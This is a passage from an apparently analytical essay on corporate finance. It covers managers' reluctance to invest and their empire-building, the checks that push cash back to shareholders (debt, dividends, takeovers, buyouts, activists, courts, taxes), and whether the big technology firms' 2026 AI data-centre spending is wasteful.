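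A company may also be right to wait. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, argue that the premium reflects the value of being able to invest later. Suppose a mine costs $100 million to open and will be worth either $140 million or $90 million next year, with equal odds. Today it is worth about $105 million, so opening it now gains $5 million. If the company waits, it can open the mine only if it turns out to be worth $140 million, and that option is worth about $18 million today. The company should therefore wait even though opening the mine now has a positive net present value, and a high enough hurdle rate would lead it to do so.

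Managers may also raise the rate to offset their subordinates' optimism, as some of the European finance chiefs mentioned earlier did. Poterba and Summers explain why this works badly. Suppose two projects each cost $100 and are truly worth $104 at a 9% cost of capital, one paying out evenly over five years and the other over ten. Their sponsors overstate every year's cash by 10%, and head office responds by raising the rate to 13%. The five-year project now appears to be worth $103 and is approved, while the ten-year project appears to be worth $97 and is rejected.

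Many managers in Gormsen and Huber's record defended steady required returns as a way to prevent empire-building and keep investment prudent. Companies with little market power did not let the gap between their required returns and their cost of capital widen much, since competitors would have taken the projects they refused. Those with more market power could keep their required returns where they were. So a rule meant to stop managers from wasting cash may be one reason companies refuse good projects, and it seems to last where competition is weakest.

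### The sceptics' reply

Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, pointed out in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that critics had accused American companies of short-term thinking since about 1980. If the early critics had been right, those companies would have been doing badly by 2018, yet their profits were close to record highs as a share of the economy. Investors in start-ups should also have earned high returns by funding the ideas that big companies neglected, but on the whole they had not.

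The comparisons with Asia that worried people in 1990 also look weaker now. American chief executives told Poterba and Summers that their Asian competitors took a longer view, and the few Japanese executives who replied agreed. Japan's economy then stagnated for much of the next two decades. The American executives also didn't think they were doing much harm, and 81% said they had never turned down a profitable investment because the stock market might punish them.

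In *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2018), the law professor Mark Roe looked for signs that short-termism had damaged the whole economy. If the stock market were causing such damage, investment should have weakened more in the United States than in countries where stock markets matter less, and research spending should have dropped. But investment also weakened in Europe and Japan, and American companies' research spending grew. Short holding periods are weak evidence of short-termism too. According to *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, a trader can profit from a long-term project before it pays off by selling once the share price reflects its value.

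Jesse Fried and Charles Wang addressed the complaint that payouts starve investment in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows* (2019). They reported that S&P 500 companies paid out about 96% of their net income from 2007 to 2016. When they included all listed companies and subtracted the shares that companies issued, the net payout was about 41% of income. Shareholders can also invest the cash they receive in younger companies, including private ones.

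These are good arguments against the claim that there is a national crisis, but they are weaker against the more limited claim that companies regularly pass up good projects. High profits don't show that a company invests enough. A company that accepts only projects returning 16% reports a higher average return than one that accepts everything above 9%, but its shareholders miss the gains from the projects in between. The steady distortion Stein described would not cause an economy to decline either.

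Moving cash to other companies doesn't replace the investments that Stein had in mind. If an airline cuts its maintenance or a software company stops training its support staff, shareholders can't make up for it by funding a biotech company. Fried and Wang find that the money does not vanish, which matters for young companies that need it.

The survey answers contradict each other less than they seem to. A chief executive who says he has never turned down a profitable project for fear of the market may still have a finance chief who trims the research budget every December. Poterba and Summers' respondents also said they would raise long-term investment by 21% on average if the market valued it properly, which is hard to reconcile with the 81%. The evidence suggests that small sacrifices are routine and probably larger at companies whose share prices react strongly to earnings, but nobody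 seems to have measured their total cost well.

### How long the manager stays

Both complaints about managers make more sense given that shareholders' claims last longer than managers stay in their jobs. In Graham and colleagues' 2003 sample, 37% of chief executives had held the job for less than four years, and 30% for ten years or more. Equilar, a company that collects data on executives, put the median time served by chief executives in the S&P 500 at 4.8 years in 2022, down from six years in 2013. Completed terms are longer than this, because a chief executive who has served five years will usually serve a few more. Shareholders' claims have no end date, and an index fund's changing set of companies will outlast every current chief executive.

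At a 9% cost of capital, a project that pays the same amount every year forever delivers only 35% of its present value in the first five years. For a company whose dividends grow by 6% a year, the figure is 13%. A manager who expects to leave in five years will therefore be gone before most of the value he is supposed to create arrives.

This gap can tempt a manager to build for the long term at shareholders' expense, like the one close to retirement described earlier, or to cut training, which raises profit now and does its damage later. The length of his projects is therefore weaker evidence of his patience than what he gives up himself, such as pay or status today, in return for results he will be held accountable for years from now.

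Salary is only part of a manager's stake. If he must hold his shares after he retires, their price gives him a reason to care about the distant future, provided investors can see how his decisions affect it. In Stein's model they cannot, so shares alone do not solve the problem of impatience.

### Amazon and Berkshire Hathaway

People who defend long retention often mention Amazon. In his first letter to shareholders, for 1997, its founder Jeff Bezos said he would put long-term market leadership ahead of short-term profit. Amazon did not make an annual profit until 2003, after losing about $3 billion in total. It paid no dividend in its first 25 years and became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

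In those first years, though, Amazon had no earnings to retain. It had to persuade outsiders to fund its losses, and raised about $2 billion by selling convertible bonds in 1999 and 2000. Jensen wanted managers to face this kind of repeated scrutiny. Investors did change their minds, and the shares lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and 2001. Amazon cut 1,300 jobs in early 2001 and promised an operating profit by the end of the year. Investors' patience with its early losses also fits Stein's prediction that they put little weight on a young company's current earnings.

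Retained cash became important to Amazon later. In 2014, the company generated $6.8 billion from its operations but reported a loss of $241 million because it was spending heavily on warehouses, devices and its cloud business. Some of that money went into a phone that failed. Outsiders could not judge the rest of the spending until 2015, when Amazon first published the cloud business's profits. Shareholders who trusted Bezos in 2014 turned out to be right, but they were relying mainly on his record and his large stake in the company.

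Berkshire Hathaway, the holding company that Warren Buffett ran from 1965 until the end of 2025, is arguably a better test of retained earnings. It paid one dividend in those sixty years, in 1967. In the 1980s, Buffett told shareholders that a company should keep its earnings only if each dollar it kept was likely to create at least a dollar of market value, and he proposed checking this over rolling five-year periods.

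The test is sound in principle. Suppose a company earns $90 million a year and is worth $1,000 million at a 9% cost of capital. If it keeps all its earnings for five years and earns 6% on them, it retains about $507 million. Its yearly profit rises to about $120 million, but at the same multiple of earnings its market value rises by only $338 million, or 67 cents for each dollar retained.

Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to how well managers reinvest earnings. Buffett later admitted that Berkshire had fallen far short of his share-price test in the early 1970s because the whole market had dropped. He replaced it with two questions: whether Berkshire's book value had grown faster than the S&P 500, and whether its shares had consistently sold for more than book value. A falling market affects the new test less, but a manager who can revise his own test can also make it easier to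 pass. Few companies publish any such test.

Berkshire's shareholders also agreed to wait. When one of them proposed a dividend in 2014, holders of its more widely owned class of shares voted against it by more than 40 to 1. Owners who wanted cash could sell their shares at a price that reflected Buffett's record, so those who kept them chose to wait.

We can't tell from either company whether long retention pays, because people chose them as examples after they had succeeded. Webvan, an online grocer, also spent heavily to win a market before making a profit, and it went bankrupt in 2001. Suppose 100 companies each keep $100 million for 20 years. Five of them earn 20% a year and the others earn 6%. The five end up with $3.8 billion each, and business books cover them. The average company ends up with about $496 million, but its owners could have had $560 million by investing the money elsewhere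 at 9%. With seven winners instead of five, the group would have come out slightly ahead. Whether retention pays therefore depends on the share of companies that win, which we can't learn by studying only the winners.

Bezos and Buffett were also unusual managers. Bezos ran Amazon for 27 years and Buffett ran Berkshire for 60, and most of each man's fortune was in his company's shares. A chief executive with a small stake and a five-year horizon can't use their argument to justify keeping as much of the profit.

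### Refusing good projects and buying bad ones

A company can invest too little in some things and too much in others at the same time, because managers find some kinds of spending easier. American accounting rules generally make a company deduct research spending from profit at once but spread the cost of a factory over the factory's life. An acquisition may even raise reported profit immediately.

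Suppose a manager has $100 million in cash, which earns 3% in the bank. He could spend it on research worth $120 million to shareholders, or on a business that earns $5 million a year forever. At a 9% cost of capital, the business is worth only about $56 million. But the research would reduce this year's pre-tax profit by $100 million. Buying the business would make the company bigger and raise yearly profit by $2 million, because $5 million of earnings would replace $3 million of interest. A manager who cares about his next results and the size of his company will buy the business. His shareholders will lose $44 million on it and miss the $20 million they would have gained from the research.

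Hurdle rates can have the same effect. At the average company in Poterba and Summers' survey, the highest and lowest hurdle rates were 11 percentage points apart. The few chief executives who explained the difference said that they applied low rates to "strategic" projects, such as entering a new market or defending market share. There can be good reasons for this, since entering a new market may create later opportunities that a forecast misses. But the lower rate also gives managers who want to expand a reason to call their projects strategic. If a company with a 9% cost of capital requires 15% from a new machine and 5% from a new market, it will reject a machine that returns 14% and enter a market that returns 6%.

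The two mistakes can offset each other in a company's total investment. A company that drops $50 million of good research and spends $50 million too much on an acquisition invests as much as before. This may be why researchers who measure total spending disagree about whether managers invest too much or too little. It may also be why studies of acquisitions and windfalls tend to find waste, while surveys of finance chiefs find excessive caution.

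Shareholders who force a company to pay out more cash hope its managers will give up bad acquisitions, but some managers will cut research instead. Managers with less cash are more likely to need new investors soon, and Stein expected that to make them care more about today's share price.

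## What has made managers return cash to shareholders?

Jensen argued that debt could make managers return cash. Suppose a company has $500 million of free cash flow a year, and its managers announce a permanent dividend of $400 million. If they want to make an acquisition next year, they can cut the dividend, and shareholders can do little except sell their shares or vote against the directors. Now suppose the company instead borrows $4 billion at 10% and uses it all to buy back shares. It owes $400 million of interest every year, and if the managers miss a payment, the lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court. This works only if the borrowed money goes to shareholders, because managers who borrow and keep the money have more to spend than before.

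In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, Jensen gathered results from earlier studies of how share prices moved over the two days around such announcements.

| What the company announced | Cases | Average change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Buying back shares, mostly with debt | 45 | +21.9% |
| Offering shareholders debt in exchange for their shares | 52 | +14.0% |
| Paying a dividend for the first time | 160 | +3.7% |
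| Raising the dividend | 281 | +1.0% |
| Borrowing and keeping the cash (industrial companies) | 248 | −0.2%, too small to tell from zero |
| Selling new shares (industrial companies) | 215 | −3.0% |
| Cutting the dividend | 48 | −3.6% |

Share prices rose most when managers gave up future cash in a form that lenders could enforce. The tax deduction for interest explains some of this, though Jensen counted 32 such results and found that 14 did not fit a pure tax explanation. Companies that buy back shares also often offer more than the market price, which itself pushes the price up. Managers who expect good profits are more willing to borrow, so investors may have been reacting to the expected profits. The studies didn't separate companies with spare cash from those without, and Jensen admitted that his theory, which applies only to companies with spare cash, fitted the results almost too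 well.

Michael Jensen did not think a company's heavy debt had to last. A company can borrow so much that it cannot carry on as before. Its managers then have to cancel expansion plans and sell divisions, and they use the proceeds to bring the debt back to a normal level.

Debt has drawbacks even when it stops waste. Companies that cannot pay go through an expensive bankruptcy, and in Stulz's model a fixed payment leaves a company unable to fund good projects in a poor year. Debt can also tempt shareholders to gamble with the lenders' money. Suppose a company has $100 million and owes $90 million next year. If it keeps the cash safe, its shareholders end up with $10 million. If it instead puts everything into a project that is equally likely to return $150 million or $30 million, it loses $10 million on average. But the shareholders get $60 million if the project succeeds and nothing if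 it fails, or $30 million on average. The lenders bear the loss, and those who expect this charge more interest.

A dividend commits managers to paying out cash only because the share price falls when they cut it. In *Shareholder Dividend Options*, Goshen compared a steady dividend to a reputation that managers build over years and would lose by cutting it. He cited a study of 80 New York Stock Exchange companies that had lost money in at least three years between 1980 and 1985. These companies reduced their dividends more often than they eliminated them, and managers of companies with long dividend records were especially unwilling to stop paying.

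The same reputation makes dividends inflexible, so managers may keep paying when the company badly needs the money.

### Back to the investors

Easterbrook argued that dividends can also restrain managers by making them regularly raise money from outside investors, who have more reason to check on managers than most shareholders do. Someone who owns 0.01% of a company pays the whole cost of investigating its managers and gets 0.01% of the benefit, so few shareholders bother. A bank about to lend $200 million has good reason to look closely, as does an underwriter, the investment bank that sells a company's new securities. Either can refuse or ask for better terms. A company that pays out $200 million and raises $200 million in the same year has the same amount to invest, but its shareholders have paid fees and taxes to have outsiders examine its managers.

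Easterbrook saw a second benefit in payouts. When a company keeps its profit, its lenders become safer, but they still collect the interest rate they set when the company was riskier. Paying out the profit reverses this transfer of value from shareholders to lenders.

Easterbrook (1984), in *Managers' Discretion and Investors' Welfare*, argued against Berle and Means that investors pay less for shares in companies whose managers they don't trust, a point similar to Jensen and Meckling's. He noted that companies issue voting shares, accept detailed restrictions from lenders and appoint outside directors even though no law requires them to. His argument applies less to a tobacco company that last sold shares decades ago.

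Goshen reported that American corporations paid for about 75% of their new investment out of their own cash flow between 1981 and 1991, and that the average listed company sold new shares only once every 18.5 years. Lenders must therefore do most of the outside checking of managers' investment plans, but they mainly care about getting their money back. If a company already has a business that reliably produces cash, its lender will be repaid whether the next factory returns 6% or 12%.

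Goshen also doubted that Easterbrook's argument explains why dividends are steady. Suppose a company invests $100 million a year and its profit alternates between $120 million and $80 million. If it pays a steady dividend of $50 million, it has to raise $30 million in good years and $70 million in bad ones. If it pays out half its profit instead, it has to raise $40 million and $60 million. Either way, investors put up $100 million over two years.

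The evidence for the basic idea is fairly good. Rozeff found that companies paid higher dividends when insiders owned less of the stock and more outsiders shared the rest. These are the companies whose shareholders most need protection. But companies with many small shareholders are often old ones with few good projects, and they would pay more anyway.

### Takeovers

An outsider can profit by buying a company whose managers waste money and stopping the waste. Say an oil company's reserves are worth $10 billion, but investors expect its managers to lose $3 billion on unprofitable wells, so its shares are worth $7 billion in total. Someone who buys the company for $9 billion and stops the drilling gains $1 billion, and the old shareholders gain $2 billion. Jensen thought this was why buying oil companies in the early 1980s was a much cheaper way to acquire oil than drilling for it.

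Mesa Petroleum, a small company run by T. Boone Pickens, set off many of these deals by bidding for much larger rivals. Jensen put shareholders' total gains from three mergers (Chevron with Gulf, Texaco with Getty, and DuPont with Conoco) at over $17 billion. Phillips and Unocal restructured under the threat of a takeover but were not sold, and ARCO restructured voluntarily.

| Company | What it did | Change in market value |
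|---|---|---|
| Phillips | Exchanged 53% of its shares for $4.5 billion of debt, raised its dividend by 25% and cut capital spending | +$1.2 billion (20%) |
| Unocal | Bought back 52% of its shares with $4.2 billion of debt and cut capital spending | +$2.2 billion (35%) |
| ARCO | Bought back 25% of its shares for $4 billion, raised its dividend by a third and cut exploration by 35% to 40% | +$3.2 billion (30%) |
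| Diamond Shamrock | Cut its cash dividend by 43% and raised exploration spending by $100 million a year | −2% |

Diamond Shamrock is the most useful row because it also reorganised but moved cash in the opposite direction, and investors disliked it. But one company is weak evidence, and all four figures measure what investors expected, not what the companies later earned. Some of the gains may also have come at other people's expense. ARCO cut its workforce by 13%, and the economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued that some takeovers pay off because the new owners break understandings with employees.

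Jensen also relied on a 1986 study by Krishna Palepu, who compared 163 companies that were bought in the 1970s with 256 that were not. Slow-growing companies with plenty of cash and little debt were more likely to be bought, as free-cash-flow theory predicts. Fast-growing companies that were short of cash were also more likely to be bought, so some buyers were supplying money rather than taking it out.

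Takeovers are an expensive way to discipline managers. Goshen explained that managers can safely waste money as long as the fall in the share price is smaller than a bidder's costs, adjusted for the chance of failure. Suppose a successful takeover would gain a bidder $100 million after the premium paid to shareholders, and the attempt would cost $40 million whether or not it succeeded. With a 60% chance of success, the bidder's expected gain before costs is $60 million, so it bids. If new defences reduce that chance to 30%, the expected gain falls to $30 million, and it doesn't bid.

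The threat of a hostile takeover seems to have weakened at the end of the 1980s. Even in 1986, a record year, only 40 of about 3,300 American takeovers were hostile tender offers, in which a bidder goes directly to shareholders against the managers' wishes, but Jensen thought many friendly deals would not have happened without the threat. According to Stulz, Jensen later blamed the weakening on several things, including the state anti-takeover laws that seem to have given managers a quieter life and the collapse in 1990 of Drexel Burnham Lambert, the bank that had sold much of the risky debt used to finance the bids. In 2001, Gregor Andrade, Mark Mitchell and Erik Stafford reported that about 14% of the American mergers they studied from the 1980s had involved a hostile bid at some point, compared with 4% of those from the 1990s.

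### Buyouts

In a leveraged buyout, a small group of investors borrows most of the money to buy a company and takes its shares off the stock market. In the 1980s deals that Jensen described, the average company had $5.25 of debt for every dollar of equity, and its top managers held over 30% of the shares. The firm that organised the buyout usually owned most of the rest and controlled the board.

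The organisers also reduced the cost of financial trouble by selling several kinds of risky security in a bundle, so that the same investors held each kind in similar proportions. These investors had little reason to fight one another if the company missed a payment. Each missed payment gave them new rights, such as seats on the board, and they could replace managers faster than shareholders could by voting.

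Buyouts grew from $1.2 billion in 1979 to $44.3 billion in 1986. Jensen wrote that fewer than a handful had gone bankrupt, but that a proper test would need time and recessions. A recession came in 1990, and in 1993 Steven Kaplan and Jeremy Stein found that only one of 41 large buyouts from 1980 to 1984 had defaulted, compared with more than a quarter of the 83 from 1985 to 1989. They thought buyers in the later years had overpaid and borrowed on worse terms.

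The best later evidence comes from Steven Davis and colleagues, who in 2019 compared thousands of American companies that private equity firms bought between 1980 and 2013 with similar companies they did not buy. Over two years, productivity rose by about 8% more at the bought companies. Relative to the comparison group, employment fell by 13% after buyouts of listed companies but rose by 13% after buyouts of private ones. The drop at listed companies fits Jensen's view that they had been too large, though a company can also cut jobs it will later need. The private companies may have lacked the money to grow before they were bought.

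### Activist investors

Hedge funds have taken over part of the raiders' role. An activist fund buys perhaps 5% to 10% of a company's shares, rather than the whole company, and presses the board to change course. *Activism and Empire Building* (Gantchev, Sevilir and Shivdasani, 2019) covers campaigns at American companies from 1995 to 2011, with a focus on acquisitions and divestitures (sales of businesses).

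Activist investors targeted empire-builders. Companies that had used their own shares to make a large or poorly received acquisition in the previous three years were twice as likely to face a campaign, while companies that had sold businesses were about a third less likely to.

In the three years after an activist investor arrived, target companies were about a third less likely to make an acquisition than similar companies. Their shares did 2.3 to 2.6 percentage points better when they announced one. They were also about 28% more likely to sell a business. Gantchev and colleagues found that acquisitions paid for with shares and with cash both fell, which suggests that activists did not reduce acquisitions mainly by draining companies of cash.

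Activist investors seem to have worked mainly by replacing the people in charge. A large or poorly received share-financed acquisition raised a chief executive's chance of dismissal almost five times as much at companies with an activist as at others. Selling a business reduced that chance by almost 40%. Activists also put new directors on boards and tied chief executives' pay more closely to the share price, and both changes were associated with fewer acquisitions.

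Activists may pick companies that were about to improve anyway. Gantchev and colleagues tested this by studying funds that already owned shares passively and then declared that they would press for changes. The companies' acquisitions fell after the switch. This is some evidence that activism caused the fall, but a fund may switch because it has learned that the board is ready to give way. Boyson, Gantchev and Shivdasani (2017), in *Activism Mergers*, found that activists' targets improved even when a takeover bid for them failed, so the gains did not come only from selling the company.

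Losing the job may also do less harm to a manager's career than it seems. Fidrmuc, Gorrín and Zhao examined 3,799 American campaigns from 2006 to 2018 and found that activists sped up chief executives' departures but usually did not damage their careers. Many went on to run private companies. Hostile campaigns, however, did lasting harm to executives' prospects. A manager who expects a friendly campaign and a decent next job has less reason to give up his empire before activists arrive.

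Critics say that activists raise the share price at the expense of the long term. This complaint is weakest when activists oppose empire-building, since avoiding a bad acquisition does the company no harm later. It is stronger when they demand cuts to research or training, for the reasons Stein gave.

### Pay in shares

Boards can also pay managers so that they lose money when they waste the company's. Stulz recounts Jensen and Murphy's 1990 finding that chief executives' wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. The executive in the earlier example had about the same exposure, with a 0.3% stake, and his higher pay outweighed his loss. Jensen and Murphy blamed the weak link on politics, because public anger at very high pay stopped boards from rewarding the best performers.

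Companies have since given executives far more shares and options, but this has created other problems. Options discourage dividends, as the 2003 tax cut showed. Stulz also describes Jensen's later worry that overvalued shares give managers a reason to manipulate earnings or make harmful investments to keep the price up. A manager whose pay depends on the share price returns cash only if he expects investors to reward him for it.

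### Courts

The most famous case of a court forcing a company to pay a dividend is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*. In 1916, the company had a surplus of about $112 million, but Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, announced that it would stop paying special dividends. It would pay only its regular dividend of $1.2 million a year and put the rest into expansion and cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10%, sued. In 1919, the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay a special dividend of about $19.3 million, on the grounds that a company exists mainly for its shareholders' profit. But it refused to stop the expansion, saying that "the judges are not business experts". Henry Ford bought out the other shareholders that year for more than $100 million.

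Courts have seldom followed the decision. American judges leave dividends to the directors unless shareholders can show fraud, bad faith or gross mismanagement. Goshen wrote in 1995 that no American court in the previous hundred years had ordered a listed company controlled by its managers to raise its ordinary dividend. Shareholders of small private companies have done better in court, and they need the courts' help more because they usually can't sell their shares at a fair price.

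A judge who wanted to force a payout would have to decide how much cash a company's future projects needed. Goshen proposed letting shareholders decide instead. Each year, a company would have to offer every shareholder her portion of its earnings, in cash or in new shares. She could take the cash if she distrusted the managers, or take the shares and leave the money with the company if she liked their plans.

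The arrangement would also let patient shareholders take shares while impatient ones took cash. Goshen thought companies had not adopted it because American tax law would tax shareholders on the full amount even if they took shares. Shareholders would still have to judge projects that managers understand better, so a company with excellent but complicated plans might have to pay out money it could have used well.

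### Taxes on keeping profit

Governments have sometimes tried to discourage companies from keeping profits by taxing what they keep. In 1936, the United States began to tax undistributed profits at rates that rose from 7% to 27% with the share of profit a company kept. A company that kept all of a $100 profit owed about $20.50, and one that kept half owed $7.50. In 1994, William Christie and Vikram Nanda reported that when President Roosevelt unexpectedly proposed the tax, companies raised their dividends and share prices rose on average. A new tax should normally lower share prices, so investors seem to have valued getting the cash more than they disliked the tax.

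But the tax also hit companies that needed the money. Charles Calomiris and Glenn Hubbard found in 1995 that some companies kept most of their profit and paid the high rates, and that their investment depended heavily on their own cash. Many were small and growing, and raising money from outside probably cost them even more than the tax. Congress reduced the tax to a token level in 1938 and soon let it expire.

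South Korea tried a similar tax from 2015 to 2017. In the most common version, a large company had to spend 80% of its income on investment, wage increases and dividends, or pay 10% of the shortfall. A company that earned 1,000 billion won and spent 500 billion owed 30 billion. Dividends were the easiest way to comply. In the first year, companies reported about 34 trillion won of dividends but only about 5 trillion won of wage increases, although they would have paid much of this anyway. The government wanted higher wages, so it first reduced the credit for dividends and then excluded them from the replacement tax in 2018.

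More recently, in 2025, South Korea extended directors' duty of loyalty to shareholders as well as the company. It also cut shareholders' top tax rate on dividends from 45% to 30% for companies with high or fast-rising payouts, starting with dividends paid in 2026. Morck and Yeung had earlier argued, in *Dividend Taxation and Corporate Governance*, that heavy taxes on dividends deter payouts and so weaken shareholders' control over managers.

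Japan has relied on publicity. In March 2023, the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked companies to explain how they would earn more than their cost of capital, and in 2024 it began publishing a list of those that had responded. Buybacks reached a record in 2024, but so did profits, so the effect of the request is unclear.

### What the checks rely on

These checks depend on three conditions, and each one fails in some companies.

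- **A replaceable agent.** Bidders, activists and boards can restrain a manager only if they can remove him. Nobody could remove Henry Ford, and the court's order lasted only until he had bought out the people who could sue him.
- **A claim that the owner can enforce or sell.** A lender can go to court over a missed payment. A shareholder in a listed company usually can't, but she can sell, and the lower share price that results may attract a bidder. An owner with neither option has to rely on the agent's goodwill.
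- **A visible measure of performance.** Anyone can see a missed interest payment, and investors can judge an acquisition within days. They may wait ten years to learn what a new factory earned, which gives a manager who wants to expand a good reason to build one.

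## Is the 2026 spending on AI data centres empire-building?

It takes years to find out what a data centre or a factory has earned. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) spent more than $210 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment, mostly for AI. They spent about $250 billion in all of 2024, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a regular tally of the companies' capital spending (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and more in 2027.

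Free-cash-flow theory gives shareholders a reason to worry, because these companies had a lot of spare cash. Their operating cash flow exceeded their capital spending by $209 billion in the year to September 2025 and by $62 billion in the year to September 2026.

### Where the cash went

Amazon's and Meta's accounts show the change in more detail. The last column covers the twelve months to September 2026, so it overlaps with 2025 by one quarter.

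| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Year to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: operating cash flow | 115.9 | 139.5 | 168.3 |
| Amazon: capital spending | 77.7 | 128.3 | 210.7 |
| Amazon: free cash flow | 38.2 | 11.2 | −42.4 |
| Meta: operating cash flow | 91.3 | 115.8 | 133.1 |
| Meta: capital spending | 39.2 | 72.2 | 108.0 |
| Meta: free cash flow | 52.1 | 43.6 | 25.1 |
| Meta: share buybacks | 30.1 | 26.2 | 0 |
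| Meta: new long-term debt | 10.4 | 29.9 | at least 54.8 |

Amazon's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its 2025 results, and those for the latest year come from Amazon (2026). Meta's figures for the first two years come from its January results (Meta, 2026), and the last column is the sum of its later quarters. Meta last bought back shares in the third quarter of 2025 and has since paid only a dividend of about $1.3 billion a quarter. A manager building an empire would cut payouts to fund expansion, but so would a loyal manager who had found excellent projects.

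Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, fitted growth rates to the combined accounts of these four companies and Oracle, a software company that also builds data centres. Between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, their cash capital spending grew by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%. At those rates, the ratio of capital spending to operating cash flow rises by 38% a year, enough to go from 72% to 100% in one year. Epoch AI projected that capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

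By the third quarter, the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft exceeded their operating cash flow. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese business report on that quarter's results, put free cash flow at −$33.5 billion for Amazon, −$9.1 billion for Alphabet, −$2.1 billion for Meta and $18.6 billion for Microsoft, a total of about −$26 billion. Including Oracle would not have improved the total, since Epoch AI found that it was already spending more than its operations brought in.

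Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. Its trends had Alphabet crossing in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 and Meta's in the third. Some of this early turn was temporary or a matter of definition. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and bought stock for its new business of selling AI chips, and Meta deducts lease payments that Epoch AI leaves out. Microsoft, however, had more cash left because suppliers delivered computing capacity late, so it spent $45 billion instead of the $50 billion it had planned.

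A company can have negative free cash flow without wasting money, and the shortfall can be temporary. Amazon's free cash flow was −$23.5 billion in the year to June 2022, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026), and had risen to $38.2 billion by 2024.

### How investors reacted

Investors' reactions to oil companies' exploration plans were some of the best early evidence for Jensen's theory, so the same test is worth trying on AI data centres. On 29 April 2026, Meta raised its planned capital spending for the year from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast*, Fortune). Its shares fell by nearly 10% in early trading the next day (*Meta stock slumps after JPM downgrade, rising capex outweighs solid results*, 2026). Analysts had expected about $125 billion, the bottom of the new range.

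Doolpa's *Meta Q1 2026* (2026), from a small news site, reported that Meta's shares closed down 8.55%, at $611.91. That would have cut Meta's market value by about $145 billion, more than fourteen times the $10 billion increase in planned spending. Even if investors had expected the whole $10 billion to be wasted, that loss would explain only a small part of the fall. Investors probably also expected more spending in later years, or disliked something else in the results.

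Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet raised its spending plans at the same time, and that its shares rose by more than 9% on the day Meta's fell. So investors weren't objecting to AI spending in general. Alphabet rents computing power to other companies and reports the revenue, while Meta uses most of its capacity to improve its advertising and build its own AI products, so the return on its spending is harder to see. Meta also blamed part of the increase on higher component prices, and paying more for the same equipment is bad news for shareholders even if the equipment is still worth buying.

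By October, investors had become less patient with Alphabet too. Its shares fell by 12.6% on 29 October, their largest one-day fall since listing, although its cloud revenue had doubled and its spending plan had not changed. Advertising revenue had disappointed, and losses on investments in other companies had reduced profit, so the fall is poor evidence of how investors viewed its data-centre spending. Amazon's shares dropped by nearly 7% in after-hours trading the same day. CNA's *Amazon slides on light fourth-quarter sales estimates, high cash burn* (2026) reported that Amazon's quarterly capital spending was about $20 billion above analysts' estimates, but Amazon also gave a weak sales forecast.

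### Companies that founders control

If managers overspend because nobody can remove them, spending should be higher where founders control the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a majority at Alphabet, because they hold special shares that carry ten votes each. Amazon and Microsoft have one vote per share and no controlling shareholder.

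| Company | Founders control the votes | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Yes | $51.4 billion | +114% |
| Meta | Yes | $34.9 billion | +80% |
| Amazon | No | $78.7 billion | +118% |
| Microsoft | No | $45.2 billion | about +30% |

The growth rates come from Fitzgerald, except Microsoft's, which is calculated from his total. Amazon, whose spending grew fastest, has no controlling founder. It also spent the most relative to the cash its operations brought in during the quarter, about $1.77 for every dollar, compared with $1.22 at Alphabet and $1.06 at Meta. Oracle falls between the companies with a controlling founder and those without one, because its founder, Larry Ellison, owns about 40% of its ordinary shares.

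Founder control therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the spending on data centres, though four or five companies are too few to rule it out. Amazon and Microsoft may also differ less from the founder-controlled companies than they seem to. Hardly anyone could afford a hostile bid for either, so their managers are also well protected from takeover, one of the main checks on empire-building.

Control may matter more for other projects. Meta's Reality Labs division, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, lost $19.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $2.2 billion. Fortune put its losses since late 2020 at about $80 billion. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, an analyst's note on the company's late-2025 results, called the division a misallocation of capital but was less worried about AI, which it credited with making Meta's advertising more valuable. A chief executive whom shareholders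 could vote out would have found it harder to fund such losses for so long.

### Are the data centres good investments?

The spending is easiest to defend at the cloud businesses, which sell computing power to customers. In the third quarter, cloud revenue grew by 39% from a year earlier at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Alphabet. Microsoft's customers had also signed contracts for $677 billion of future business, 73% more than a year earlier.

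Amazon's cloud division, AWS, earned operating profit of $17.8 billion in the quarter, up from $11.4 billion. Over a full year, an increase of that size would add $25.6 billion. Amazon as a whole invested about $116 billion in the year to September 2025. If we credit that year's investment with the increase, the return is 22% before tax. If we credit the following year's $211 billion instead, it is 12%. Both figures understate the return because some of the money went into warehouses and other businesses. But some of the extra profit came from older equipment, and the cost of new equipment will reduce AWS's profit for years after the purchase. The calculation has the same weakness as the 1970 study of retained earnings, because the answer depends on how long we assume an investment takes to pay off.

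The life of the equipment matters just as much. Alphabet said about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. If $100 of servers brings in $22.30 a year for six years after running costs, it earns 9% a year. If better chips make the servers worthless after four years, four years of that income is worth only $72 today at the same rate, a loss within the range that analysts estimated for oil exploration in the early 1980s.

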